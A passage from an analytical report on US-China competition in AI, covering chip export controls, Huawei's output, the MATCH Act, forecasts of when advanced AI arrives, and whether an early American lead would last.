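to reach the level the United States has already achieved. If China could copy the new algorithms immediately, the advantage would stay at ten times and the lag would fall to about seven months.

Keeping methods and models secret would therefore become much more valuable. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closed the loopholes in its export controls and stopped distillation. It cites an estimate that stricter controls would give America about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. With shared algorithms and g = 15, that would give a lead of less than 11 months. A 24-month lead would require 225 times as much computing power, so most of it would have to come from algorithms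 that China couldn't copy.

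## Have export controls slowed China's chip industry or hastened it?

Export controls have probably both hastened and slowed China's chip industry. Huawei has gained customers it would otherwise have had to compete for, because the United States keeps Nvidia's best chips out of China. But the United States also keeps out chipmaking machines and HBM, which limits how many chips Huawei can make. So far the limits on supply seem to matter more, because Huawei has more orders than it can fill and still produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. That could change in the 2030s if Chinese companies learn to make the machines and memory themselves.

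### The case that the controls backfired

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the best-known critic of the controls. In May 2025 he called them a failure (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*). By then, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to 50%, from 95% when President Biden took office in January 2021. In 2026 Huang put the share at zero and said the policy had "already largely backfired" (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*).

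Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang argues that China will develop AI with or without Nvidia. In his view, if Chinese developers can't buy American chips, they will buy Huawei's, giving Huawei the revenue and experience it needs to improve. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’* reports that Huang said Huawei was "flourishing in our absence". David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has similarly argued that letting Chinese AI run on American chips is better than giving China a reason to build its own.

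*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, puts the cost of the controls to American and allied companies at hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies that lose Chinese sales have less to spend on research, so the controls could weaken the industry they are meant to protect. The essay also cites Huawei's efforts to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China as a sign that Chinese companies are hard to hold back.

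### The case that they work

Anthropic replies that Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the controls began in October 2022. The government had launched its Made in China 2025 plan and its main chip investment fund years earlier. On this view, China would have tried to replace Nvidia anyway, and the controls keep it from getting the tools it needs to succeed. Anthropic sees "little evidence" that China's efforts will challenge the American lead in computing power.

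Epoch AI similarly concludes that the controls limit how well Huawei's chips perform and how many it can make, because they block its access to EUV machines and foreign HBM.

Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia loses sales because of the controls, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs that would use the chips. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology companies have used the idea of a race with China to argue for opposite policies, with Anthropic asking for tighter controls and Nvidia for looser ones.

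Huang has recently changed his tone. He returned as chief executive after an 11-day ouster in November 2026. On December 3 he told a Senate committee that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). He was talking about how China obtains restricted technology, and his testimony doesn't contradict his earlier claim that the controls help Huawei.

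### Two kinds of control

The two sides are partly talking about different controls, which affect Huawei in opposite ways. Huang mostly means the controls on finished chips, which Nvidia sells. Anthropic and Epoch AI base their case more on the controls on chipmaking machines and memory.

| What the US restricts | Effect on Huawei | Chinese companies that gain a protected market |
|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | More customers | Huawei, Cambricon and other chip designers |
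| HBM | Fewer chips to sell | CXMT and XMC |
| Chipmaking machines | Fewer chips to sell | Toolmakers such as Naura |

The argument that export controls backfire also applies to chipmaking tools and memory. Huawei has to buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from CXMT because it can't legally buy it from SK Hynix, and SMIC has a reason to try Chinese tools that it would otherwise have ignored. But these suppliers need years to catch up, and Huawei makes fewer chips in the meantime.

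The amount of protection Huawei gets from the chip controls has also changed. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that a recent change in the rules cut the performance gap between restricted and unrestricted chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. The best chip that China could legally buy therefore became

23.6 / 3.54 ≈ 6.7

times as fast, which matches the step from the H20 to the H200. An H20 is then worth only about 0.15 H100-equivalents, compared with about 0.8 for Huawei's Ascend 910C. As long as the H20 was the best legal alternative, Huawei had the faster chip on paper, though the H20 had better software. The H200, at 1 H100-equivalent, beats both the 910C and the 950.

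In January 2026 Washington loosened the controls on finished chips but kept those on machines and HBM. If Huawei's sales had then collapsed, that would have been strong evidence for Huang's view that the chip controls were helping the company. But Beijing held up most of the H200s, so the change didn't show how Huawei would fare against them.

### Did the controls increase state funding?

Anthropic is right about the order of events. China set up its main chip fund, the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, in 2014. The fund had about 139 billion yuan in its first round, 204 billion in its second (2019), and 344 billion in its third (2024).

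The fund's second round was 47% larger than the first, and the third was 69% larger than the second. If the third had also grown by 47%, it would have been about 300 billion yuan, so the controls might explain the remaining 45 billion yuan or so, which is less than $7 billion. But two increases are too few to establish a trend, and the United States had already restricted Huawei in May 2019, before the second round. These figures also exclude tax breaks and money from local governments.

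The controls made a difference even though China already wanted to make its own chips. After the state had funded the domestic chip industry for more than six years, Nvidia still had 95% of the Chinese market because Chinese AI companies preferred its chips. The controls changed what those companies bought more than what the government wanted. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* similarly calls self-sufficiency a long-standing goal to which the controls have unintentionally added impetus.

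### What Huawei's sales show

Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, based on orders from companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Analysts at Bernstein think Nvidia's share of the Chinese market could fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8% in the coming years. They attribute this both to American restrictions and to Beijing's pressure on companies to buy Chinese chips.

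Some of Huawei's new revenue almost certainly comes from customers who would have preferred Nvidia. But demand for AI chips has grown everywhere, and Nvidia is roughly doubling its output each year while selling little to China. Huawei would probably have grown without the controls too. It might even have grown faster, since it could have had its chips made by TSMC and bought HBM from South Korea.

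The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* reports a recent 60% price rise for the Ascend 950DT. The rise fits both positions equally well, because both kinds of control would increase the price. A seller can charge more when its main competitor has to leave the market, and also when it has fewer chips to sell.

Quantities are more informative, because a protected market should raise Huawei's output while a shortage of parts should hold it back. Caixin's *How U.S. Tech Blockade Sparked China’s AI Chip Boom* (2026) cites a state-backed institute's estimate that China's demand for domestic AI computing power grew by 417% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while supply grew by 128%. If supply had met all demand a year earlier, it would now meet only

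2.28 / 5.17 ≈ 44%

of it. Both figures come from a single institute, and demand depends on the price. Still, they are hard to reconcile with Huang's claim that China has "all the chips they need".

They also suggest that more customers can't raise Huawei's output much right now. If it is already selling everything it can make, losing Nvidia as a competitor lets it charge more but doesn't give it more HBM. The extra profit could pay for research and new factories, so the backfire effect would appear over several years. By the same reasoning, selling H200s to China would do little to reduce Huawei's output this year.

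### DeepSeek's order

DeepSeek's plan to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs is better evidence of a longer-term benefit to Huawei. At the price of about $37,000 that Huawei was quoting in September, the order would cost

160,000 × $37,000 ≈ $5.9 billion

or about half of Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for 2026. A customer this large can probably get a discount, and not all of the chips will arrive this year.

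Huawei may gain more from its relationship with DeepSeek than from the money. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek let Huawei adapt its software to the V4 model before release but didn't give Nvidia or AMD the same access. Huang fears that Nvidia will lose this kind of experience. Alibaba Cloud and Tencent Cloud offered V4 within hours of its release in April 2026, and the resulting demand helped raise the price of Huawei's 950PR chip by about 20%.

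However, DeepSeek wants these chips for running its models, not training them. We also don't know what DeepSeek would have bought given a free choice. In its account of China's computing power, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years. So the order shows that the controls and Beijing's policies have made DeepSeek a useful customer for Huawei, but it doesn't show that Huawei could have won DeepSeek's business in open competition.

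### Why Beijing's refusal matters

Beijing's decision to hold up Nvidia's H200 chips weakens the case for selling chips to China to limit Huawei's growth. If Beijing keeps Nvidia out, Huawei still has a protected market after Washington lifts its controls. Chinese companies could hardly follow both governments' rules on the H200s. According to Tom's Hardware, Beijing told technology companies to use Nvidia hardware mainly abroad, while the United States required Chinese buyers to use the H200s inside China.

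But Beijing had allowed Nvidia to dominate the market before the controls. Three years of restrictions may have convinced it that relying on American chips was dangerous. If so, the controls caused the refusal, and lifting them later didn't undo that effect. Beijing might also have turned against Nvidia anyway once Huawei's chips were good enough. So although the refusal shows what the government wants in 2026, we can't infer from it what the government would have wanted without the controls.

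Chinese companies don't all agree with their government. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said access to American chips would make a "huge" difference and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency.

### Evidence that the supply controls hurt

CSIS notes that China's chip output fell by 9.8% in 2022, but this is weak evidence that export controls slowed the industry. The controls began on October 7 of that year, so to cause the whole drop they would have had to cut output in the remaining 12 weeks by about 40%. Most of the chips China made were also simple ones that the controls didn't cover.

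CSIS's stronger evidence is that SMIC remains close to the 7 nm class. CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* also finds that China is heavily constrained across the supply chain, especially in lithography and memory.

Huawei's purchases may be the best evidence that Chinese suppliers weren't good enough. It used a shell company to get wafers from TSMC and stockpiled Samsung's HBM.

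Without the HBM controls, even a quarter of SMIC's advanced capacity would have been enough to make roughly 1.25 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026, based on SemiAnalysis's estimate of that capacity. That is around a million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei's total expected output for the year.

Without the controls, Huawei could have kept buying HBM from Samsung, so CXMT's HBM would probably be less advanced. Huawei would be stronger today, but China's supply chain would be weaker in 2030.

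### How long does denial last?

Past attempts to deny a country technology have lasted anywhere from about a year to several decades. In April 2015, the United States refused to let Intel supply processors for an upgrade to Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer. Fourteen months later, China unveiled a faster one, Sunway TaihuLight, which used Chinese-designed processors. But Chinese engineers had been working on that processor family for years, and TaihuLight needed only 40,960 of them. Making millions of chips, as Huawei has to, depends much more on factories.

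Western controls on the Soviet Union lasted far longer. The United States and its allies coordinated them through CoCom, a committee that existed from 1949 to 1994. Soviet engineers copied IBM's System/360 computers, but IBM had moved on to its next generation before the copies were ready. The Soviet computer industry never caught up. It also had problems unrelated to export controls, and the Soviet Union was much less involved in world manufacturing than China is.

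China's recent experience falls between these cases.

| Technology | Restricted since | Chinese replacement by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | October 2022 | On sale, about four years behind Nvidia |
| Some immersion DUV machines | 2023 | About five machines planned for the year |
| HBM | December 2024 | CXMT yields of 20% to 30% |
| EUV machines | ASML has never shipped any to China | A prototype that had made no working chips by August |

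China replaced finished chips soonest, partly because Huawei already knew how to design them and could use foreign machines and parts. It has made the least progress on EUV, which requires optics that only one company makes well enough. This suggests that export controls stay effective for longer when a country has to reproduce a whole network of specialised suppliers, but four examples are too few to establish a rule.

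Restrictions can also hold a company back in one area but not in another. Geopolitical Monitor's *US Export Controls and China’s ‘Good Enough’ AI Stack* warns that equipment controls could hold back the memory maker CXMT as they did YMTC, which the United States put on its Entity List in 2022. Yet by 2025 YMTC was good enough at hybrid bonding that Samsung licensed its patents.

### The MATCH Act

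The United States may soon tighten its equipment controls considerably. In April 2026, members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which covers sales of chipmaking machines and the servicing of machines already in China.

A bipartisan bill in Congress has two main parts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. One would ban selling immersion DUV machines to anyone in China. The other would restrict equipment, spare parts and technical support for all factories and subsidiaries of SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei. The current rules focus more on individual factories. Supporters of the bill say this lets Chinese companies buy machines for an older factory and later move them to an advanced one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to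 U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026).

Servicing is a large gap in the current controls. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research can't service machines in China's advanced factories, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. Chipmakers depend on this servicing to keep production running and improve the machines' performance. SMIC can therefore get more out of the machines it already has, even without buying new ones.

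Under the bill, the US government would have 150 days to persuade its allies to adopt similar controls, with a possible extension of up to 90 days. If they refused, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' machines. If the bill became law on December 31, 2026, the deadline would be May 30, 2027, or as late as August 28 with an extension.

The bill is close to passing. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval it needed to be included in the final version of the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one. Negotiators also softened the rules on servicing restricted machines. An earlier version would have banned ASML and other companies from servicing them, but the new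 version would allow it with American permission. The effect will depend on how often the Commerce Department grants that permission.

The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. That would protect Huawei's market, while the other bill would limit its supply.

### Dutch and Japanese resistance

Dutch Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said during a visit to Beijing on November 25 that his government was focused on making sure the MATCH Act doesn't pass, reports Zhang (2026) in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*. The Netherlands already requires licences for some immersion machines, but it wants to set its own export rules. Its foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Netherlands calls US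 bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*.

Japan's position is less explicit. It lets Tokyo Electron service machines that it might no longer allow the company to sell. The Cairo Review describes both countries as unwilling participants in the original controls. Japan could also lose lithography sales, because the ban would cover Nikon's immersion machines.

ASML has the most at stake. China accounted for 29.1% of its net sales in 2025, and it expects about 20% in 2026. The bill could cost it up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the restrictions would only make Chinese companies develop their own machines faster. This is Huang's argument applied to equipment, and it also comes from a company that would lose sales.

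Dassen may well be right about the incentive, but Chinese toolmakers couldn't quickly replace ASML's immersion machines. If China bought 29.1% of the 131 that ASML shipped in 2025, it got about 38. The actual number was probably higher, because China buys no EUV machines, which account for much of ASML's revenue elsewhere. Chinese companies plan to make around 20 immersion machines in 2027. Those machines also contain important foreign parts, so stricter controls could slow their production too.

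## Who leads if advanced AI comes soon, and who if it comes late?

The United States will probably lead if AI takes over AI research before about 2030, because Chinese companies can't replace foreign chipmaking machines and memory by then. If AI takes over in the late 2030s instead, China could be ahead, because it may have enough chips of its own to go with its power plants and factories. China's chip industry has almost no effect on when AI takes over AI research, but an investment slump in the West or a conflict over Taiwan could shift the date by years.

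### The argument from timing

The AI Futures Project made this argument in *Why America Wins*, which defends its April 2025 scenario, AI 2027. In the scenario, AI does more and more of the work of improving AI, and progress becomes explosive in 2027 and 2028. China stays three to six months behind. But the group concedes that if this "intelligence explosion" doesn't come until the 2030s, China "will be in a strong position".

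Its main premise is that the United States has five times as much AI computing power as China and will keep that ratio through 2027. The group also expects China to need years to make its own chips. If Washington keeps enforcing its export controls poorly, China may produce significant quantities in the early 2030s. Strict enforcement that also covers equipment and components could delay China's chip independence until the late 2030s. The group doesn't think electricity or talent can make up for the missing chips before then.

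The main premise has held up well. China's share of the world's AI computing power is still only 10% to 15%, and American companies' lead in spending has grown. China also hasn't visibly pooled its chips in one national project, though the group assumed it would start doing so in 2026.

The premise about chip independence is harder to judge because "independence" can mean either that China makes every part of an AI chip at home or that it makes as many AI chips as the United States and its allies.

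The first is plausible for the early 2030s, apart from EUV. Rhodium Group reports that foreign companies still have about three quarters of China's market for chipmaking equipment. But sales by the five largest Chinese toolmakers have been growing by 36% a year, while those of the five largest foreign ones have been shrinking by 3%. If the whole market followed these rates, the two sides would be equal after

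ln(3) / ln(1.36 / 0.97) ≈ 3.3 years

or around the middle of 2029. Lithography would take longer.

The second is much further off. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is about as much AI computing power as the whole world had at the end of 2025, but only 3% to 18% of Nvidia's output. China could therefore be independent and still far behind. The main reason is memory. Rhodium Group calculates that SMIC could supply enough logic dies for 1.2 million to more than 6 million Ascend chips as early as 2027, depending on yields and how much capacity Huawei gets, but that a shortage of HBM will keep the number of finished chips lower.

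Washington has been both lenient and strict on enforcement. In 2026 it allowed H200 sales, then restricted remote access, and Congress may soon pass the MATCH Act. The AI Futures Project thinks a lot depends on enforcement. If it is weak, the project expects a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink to almost nothing by 2030, while strict enforcement could preserve a strong lead until 2035 or beyond. The weak-enforcement forecast now looks too pessimistic for the United States, at least on hardware, since even Huawei's best case for 2030 leaves the company far behind.

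The group imagines that China might eventually have two to four times as much talent as the United States. It doubts this would matter much, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. It notes that OpenAI spends six times as much on computing as on staff.

The group worries most about AI that humans can't control and would like both countries to stop racing. It isn't neutral about the size of the American lead, because a large one supports its case that the United States can be careful without falling behind.

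### How others see the race

Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028 in May 2026. In one, the US government tightens chip controls and stops the distillation of American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China doesn't match the breakthroughs of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the US government does nothing or loosens the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up for the gap by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces. It also exports cheap data centres with Huawei chips. It can spare these chips because American chips supply part of its home market.

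The second scenario is close to the present, in which Chinese models trail by about six to eight months. Anthropic is asking whether the United States can make this gap much wider. Chips alone probably can't widen it that much, since an elevenfold advantage in computing power corresponds to a lead of less than 11 months. Because Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, its scenarios don't cover a later arrival.

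Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the company is preparing to list on the stock market. It therefore has an obvious reason to describe 2026 as "the breakaway opportunity for American AI".

Rhodium Group looks further ahead, to 2035, and puts less weight on who has the best model. In its "Game Over" scenario, Washington gives up export controls in exchange for Chinese minerals and alienates its allies. Power shortages limit American data centres, Chinese robots collect data that improves the next generation of robots, and China develops its own equivalent of EUV by 2035. In the "Winning" scenario, the allies combine their markets and find other sources of minerals. They also stop trying to hold China at a fixed process node and focus on having more total computing power.

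Rhodium Group describes the two scenarios as choices rather than predictions. Neither includes an intelligence explosion, though the firm says self-improving AI could increase the American advantage. The firm has less at stake than Anthropic, but it plans a series of studies on the kind of coalition it recommends.

China's strategy seems closer to Rhodium Group's picture. Scott Alexander calls it "fast follow" in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. In his account, China spends about ten years catching up in chips, accepts that its models will be a year or two behind in the meantime, and tries to win by using them better in factories, drones and robots. The plan is sensible if AI remains a tool, but terrible if the leader reaches superintelligence within that one- to two-year gap. Alexander concludes that Chinese leaders mostly don't believe in superintelligence.

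His account comes largely from private conversations, but it has some support. Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers want AI as a general-purpose technology and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Beijing's targets also concern use. It wants AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, although Rhodium Group finds such targets too vague to measure. Some Chinese companies do aim for AGI. Zhipu's Tang Jie told his employees in July that the company was still pursuing it.

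Alexander expects China to compete seriously on computing power from about 2035, and probably to have a large advantage after that. China has more factories and electricity, and it could make Huawei sell chips at little profit. He puts Nvidia's margin at 90%, so an equally good Chinese chip sold at cost would be a tenth of Nvidia's price, or a quarter if the margin is 75%. Huawei is not selling at cost today, since it asks nearly as much for an Ascend 950DT as Nvidia does for the much faster B300.

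Alexander says in a post copied on Scene Wiki's *AI 2027* that he helps the AI Futures Project with its blog, so his agreement with the group isn't independent support. His essay also argues that safety laws won't make America lose the race, which is easier to defend if the American lead is large.

### When might it happen?

Forecasts range from 2027 to 2050 and later, partly because they concern different things. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", at which point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone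 than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

The forecasting website Metaculus has two questions on general AI, and its July 2026 question list shows the community's dates for both. The easier one requires a single system to pass several tests, including a Turing test and a video game. The harder one adds tasks such as assembling a model car. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, for which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in April and May 2026, defines AGI as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical job.

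| Forecaster | Milestone | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August | Automated coder | As fast as technically feasible | November 2027 (median) |
| Halstead, August | Automated coder | As fast as technically feasible | January 2029 (median) |
| Lifland, August | Automated coder | As fast as technically feasible | January 2030 (median) |
| AI Futures Project, November | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
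| AI Futures Project, November | AI better than top experts at virtually everything | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | None | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI | It arrives before 2100 | 2050 (median) |

The experts gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, so their median implies only about a 40% chance by 2050. Their definition of AGI is about as demanding as the AI Futures Project's definition of expert-level AI, so the two groups really disagree by more than 20 years. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks recent benchmark results show that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

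The AI Futures Project moved its dates forward in November mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives its central estimate. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about

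1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

times its former level. Even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's earlier forecasts had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

A result this surprising could come from an error in the model or in the measurement. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. At 1.4, the part due to AI would be only about 1.3. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said the details could help other companies go faster.

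The group's dates have also moved a lot before. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Kokotajlo's median was then late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that he had moved it to mid-2028 by April 2026. By August 2026, he had moved it to November 2027.

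A simple calculation from the August update shows why such forecasts are unstable. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers twice as fast, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. He assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially, doubling every d months. The time left is then

d × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 4.25 × d months

If the doubling time is five months, as he estimates, the automated coder arrives in May 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys suggest a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would move the date to November 2027, while a doubling time of 12 months would move it to November 2030. Employees may well overestimate how much AI helps them, and nobody has measured the doubling time well enough to choose between these dates.

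### What China would have by then

The table combines the earlier findings on chips, power and industry. The last column is a judgement about who would have the more capable AI at first.

| Arrival | Chinese chips | Chinese power | Chinese industry | Likely leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 4% of Nvidia's output in 2026; about 1% in 2028 with only Chinese memory | Far more than its chips need | Installs nine times as many robots a year as the United States | United States |
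| 2029–2032 | 3% to 18% of Nvidia's output in 2030, if all goes well; probably no EUV in production | Enough for 280 GW of data centres in 2030 | About half the world's capacity for older, simpler chips | United States, less certainly |
| 2033–2040 | EUV perhaps in production; output might match Nvidia's by 2035 at the earliest | Ahead, unless new kinds of American power plants succeed | Probably still the largest base | Unclear |
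| Later | Could match the West, but no detailed forecast exists | Unknown | Unknown | China, if its chips have caught up |

The AI Futures Project's phrase "the 2030s" covers years in which China's position could differ considerably. In 2031, China would probably have a working chip industry, but one much smaller than the American-led one. By 2038, it might have its own EUV machines and a decade of experience with HBM. China's position seems strong only in the 2038 case, unless AI in 2031 depends more on factories than on data centres.

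Analysts at Bernstein are more optimistic about China. They estimate that it could match American computing power by 2035, and have more than three times as much if American companies run short of electricity, according to a summary in AllMind's *Can China achieve AI supremacy?* They put China at about 5 zettaFLOPS (one zettaFLOPS is 10^21 operations per second) and the United States at 35. To close that sevenfold gap in nine years, China's total would have to grow 24% a year relative to America's. Nvidia's and Huawei's plans suggest the gap will widen until at least 2028, so China would have to grow even faster after that.

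Even a single forecaster's uncertainty can cover the whole range in the table. In August, Lifland's median forecast for the automated coder was January 2030, but he gave a 10% chance that it would come before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

### Would an early lead last?

If AI speeds up research enough, the question of who leads could be settled before China's hardware catches up. Anthropic expects a lead in computing power to produce a lead in algorithms, especially once AI does the research.

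METR's findings allow a rough test. Suppose American labs are seven months ahead and now progress 1.9 times as fast as before, while Chinese labs continue at the old speed. After a year, the American lead would be

7 + 0.9 × 12 ≈ 18 months

of progress at China's speed. But Chinese models have stayed within about four to eight months on most measures in 2026. One explanation is that those measures compare released models, while METR credits much of the acceleration to models that Anthropic hasn't released. They also look backwards, and the backward-looking gap would have grown only to about nine months. Chinese labs may also have sped up, since they can use AI in their research too.

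How quickly the lead could grow depends on how much chips limit AI researchers. Users of Anthropic's best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive, yet the company's progress less than doubled. Some of that difference probably comes from people overrating their own productivity, and the figures cover different periods. But time spent waiting for experiments to finish could also explain some of it.

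Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that better researchers use chips more efficiently. He writes that about half of AI's growth since 2020 has come from better algorithms, and that this half could speed up without more chips. When he and his colleagues asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI assistants but no extra chips, most said somewhat faster. He expects these gains to compound and lead to superintelligence in about a year. At that speed, a country seven months behind would still be competing when the leader was more than halfway to superintelligence.

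If American companies train a superhuman AI researcher soon, Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps even the model's weights. That would give China equally good AI, but China would still have fewer chips, so the United States could run many more copies of the AI researcher.

An early lead in AI also wouldn't quickly cancel China's ninefold lead in installing robots. If robots double every year, even a 24-month lead, the longest in Anthropic's scenario, would let the United States only quadruple its robots before China starts doubling its own. To close the gap, the United States would need faster growth or a way to stop China from following.

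Cyberattacks might be one way to do that. Anthropic says its Mythos Preview model can find software flaws and combine them into attacks on its own. The company warns that China could have used such a model against American infrastructure if it had built one first. A few months' lead could matter a great deal in a cyber conflict, but it matters less if both countries mainly use AI to build things.

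### Does China's hardware bring the date forward?

Adding China's chips to the world's total has very little effect on when advanced AI arrives. Suppose the effective compute behind the best models grows 15-fold a year, and Chinese factories add 4% to the world's computing power. If all of it helped the leading lab, that lab would reach every milestone earlier by

ln(1.04) / ln(15) ≈ 0.0145 years

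or about five days. Even if one counts all the chips now in China, including the American ones, and assumes they make up 12% of the world's total, the gain is only 17 days.

Both figures are probably too high. Chinese chips mostly serve Chinese labs, which are behind, so the chips don't directly help anyone reach a milestone first. But Chinese labs do help the leader when they publish better methods.

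China's hardware would matter more if advanced AI comes late. If China doubled the world's computing power in the late 2030s, advanced AI would arrive three months sooner if growth were still 15-fold a year. Growth might have slowed to threefold a year by then, in which case the same doubling would bring advanced AI almost eight months sooner. China could also be the leader by then, and the arrival date would then depend on its chips.

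Fear of China could have a larger effect than China's chips. Anthropic warns that if Chinese models are close behind, American companies will release new ones faster and with less testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate them. It also says Chinese labs are less careful, citing a count from last year in which only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations. Fear of falling behind could lead a company or a government not to pause, and a six-month pause would delay the leader about 35 times as long as a 4% loss of computing power.

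Ordinary safety rules would delay a lab much less than a pause would. Alexander estimates that the laws now under discussion would add 1% to 2% to the cost of training. If this left a lab with 2% less computing power, the delay would be less than three days according to the formula.

### What could move the date by years

A fall in Western investment would matter much more. Rhodium Group asks whether shortages or unsustainable financing could end the AI building boom and give China time to catch up. The table shows how long a thousandfold increase in effective compute, an arbitrary target, would take if algorithmic efficiency kept tripling each year.

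| Supply of computing power | Growth in effective compute | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Grows fivefold a year | 15-fold a year | 2.6 years |
| Investment falls, and it grows 1.5-fold a year | 4.5-fold a year | 4.6 years |
| No new chips | Threefold a year | 6.3 years |

An investment slump could delay a milestone from 2029 to 2031, and a longer slump could delay it until years when China might have EUV. The delays could be even longer than this, because having fewer chips for experiments would also slow improvements in algorithms. If AI did more of the research, these delays would be shorter.

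But a slump would also hurt China in some ways. CXMT earns its enormous profits because the AI boom has made memory expensive, and it needs them to build factories. Chinese labs would also have fewer new American models to learn from. But Beijing could keep paying for chip factories when private investors wouldn't, so China would probably gain on balance, though by less than the length of the delay.

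A conflict over Taiwan could lead to the outcome in the last row of the table, because TSMC makes nearly all of the best AI chips there. Rhodium Group thinks the risk of serious pressure on Taiwan short of war is elevated while Trump is president. China might also try to gain control over Taiwan's chip exports without stopping production. Either would push other countries to speed up building chip factories outside Taiwan, but the factories would still take years to complete.

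The United States would still have the chips it already owned. If Epoch AI's forecasts are right, Nvidia will make about 170 million H100-equivalents from 2026 to 2028. If the United States got 72% of them, its current share of the world's AI computing power, it would have more than 120 million. Huawei would need seven to ten years to make as many at the rate in Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030. It would probably make them more slowly in a conflict, since SMIC and CXMT depend on foreign machines, spare parts and servicing.

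If TSMC stopped production in 2028, the United States would probably remain ahead for several years while progress slowed everywhere. A stop in the late 2030s could instead leave China with most of the world's new supply of AI chips, if China made as many as Nvidia by then.

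## How long can control of the chip supply serve to govern AI?

Control of the chip supply can probably limit China's share of the world's AI computing power into the 2030s, but it can't prevent dangerous training runs in China. The country already has the equivalent of around 2 million H100s, enough for twenty simultaneous runs on 100,000 H100s each. Preventing such runs would take Beijing's cooperation and would get harder every year, because better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model on fewer chips.

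### Why governments focus on chips

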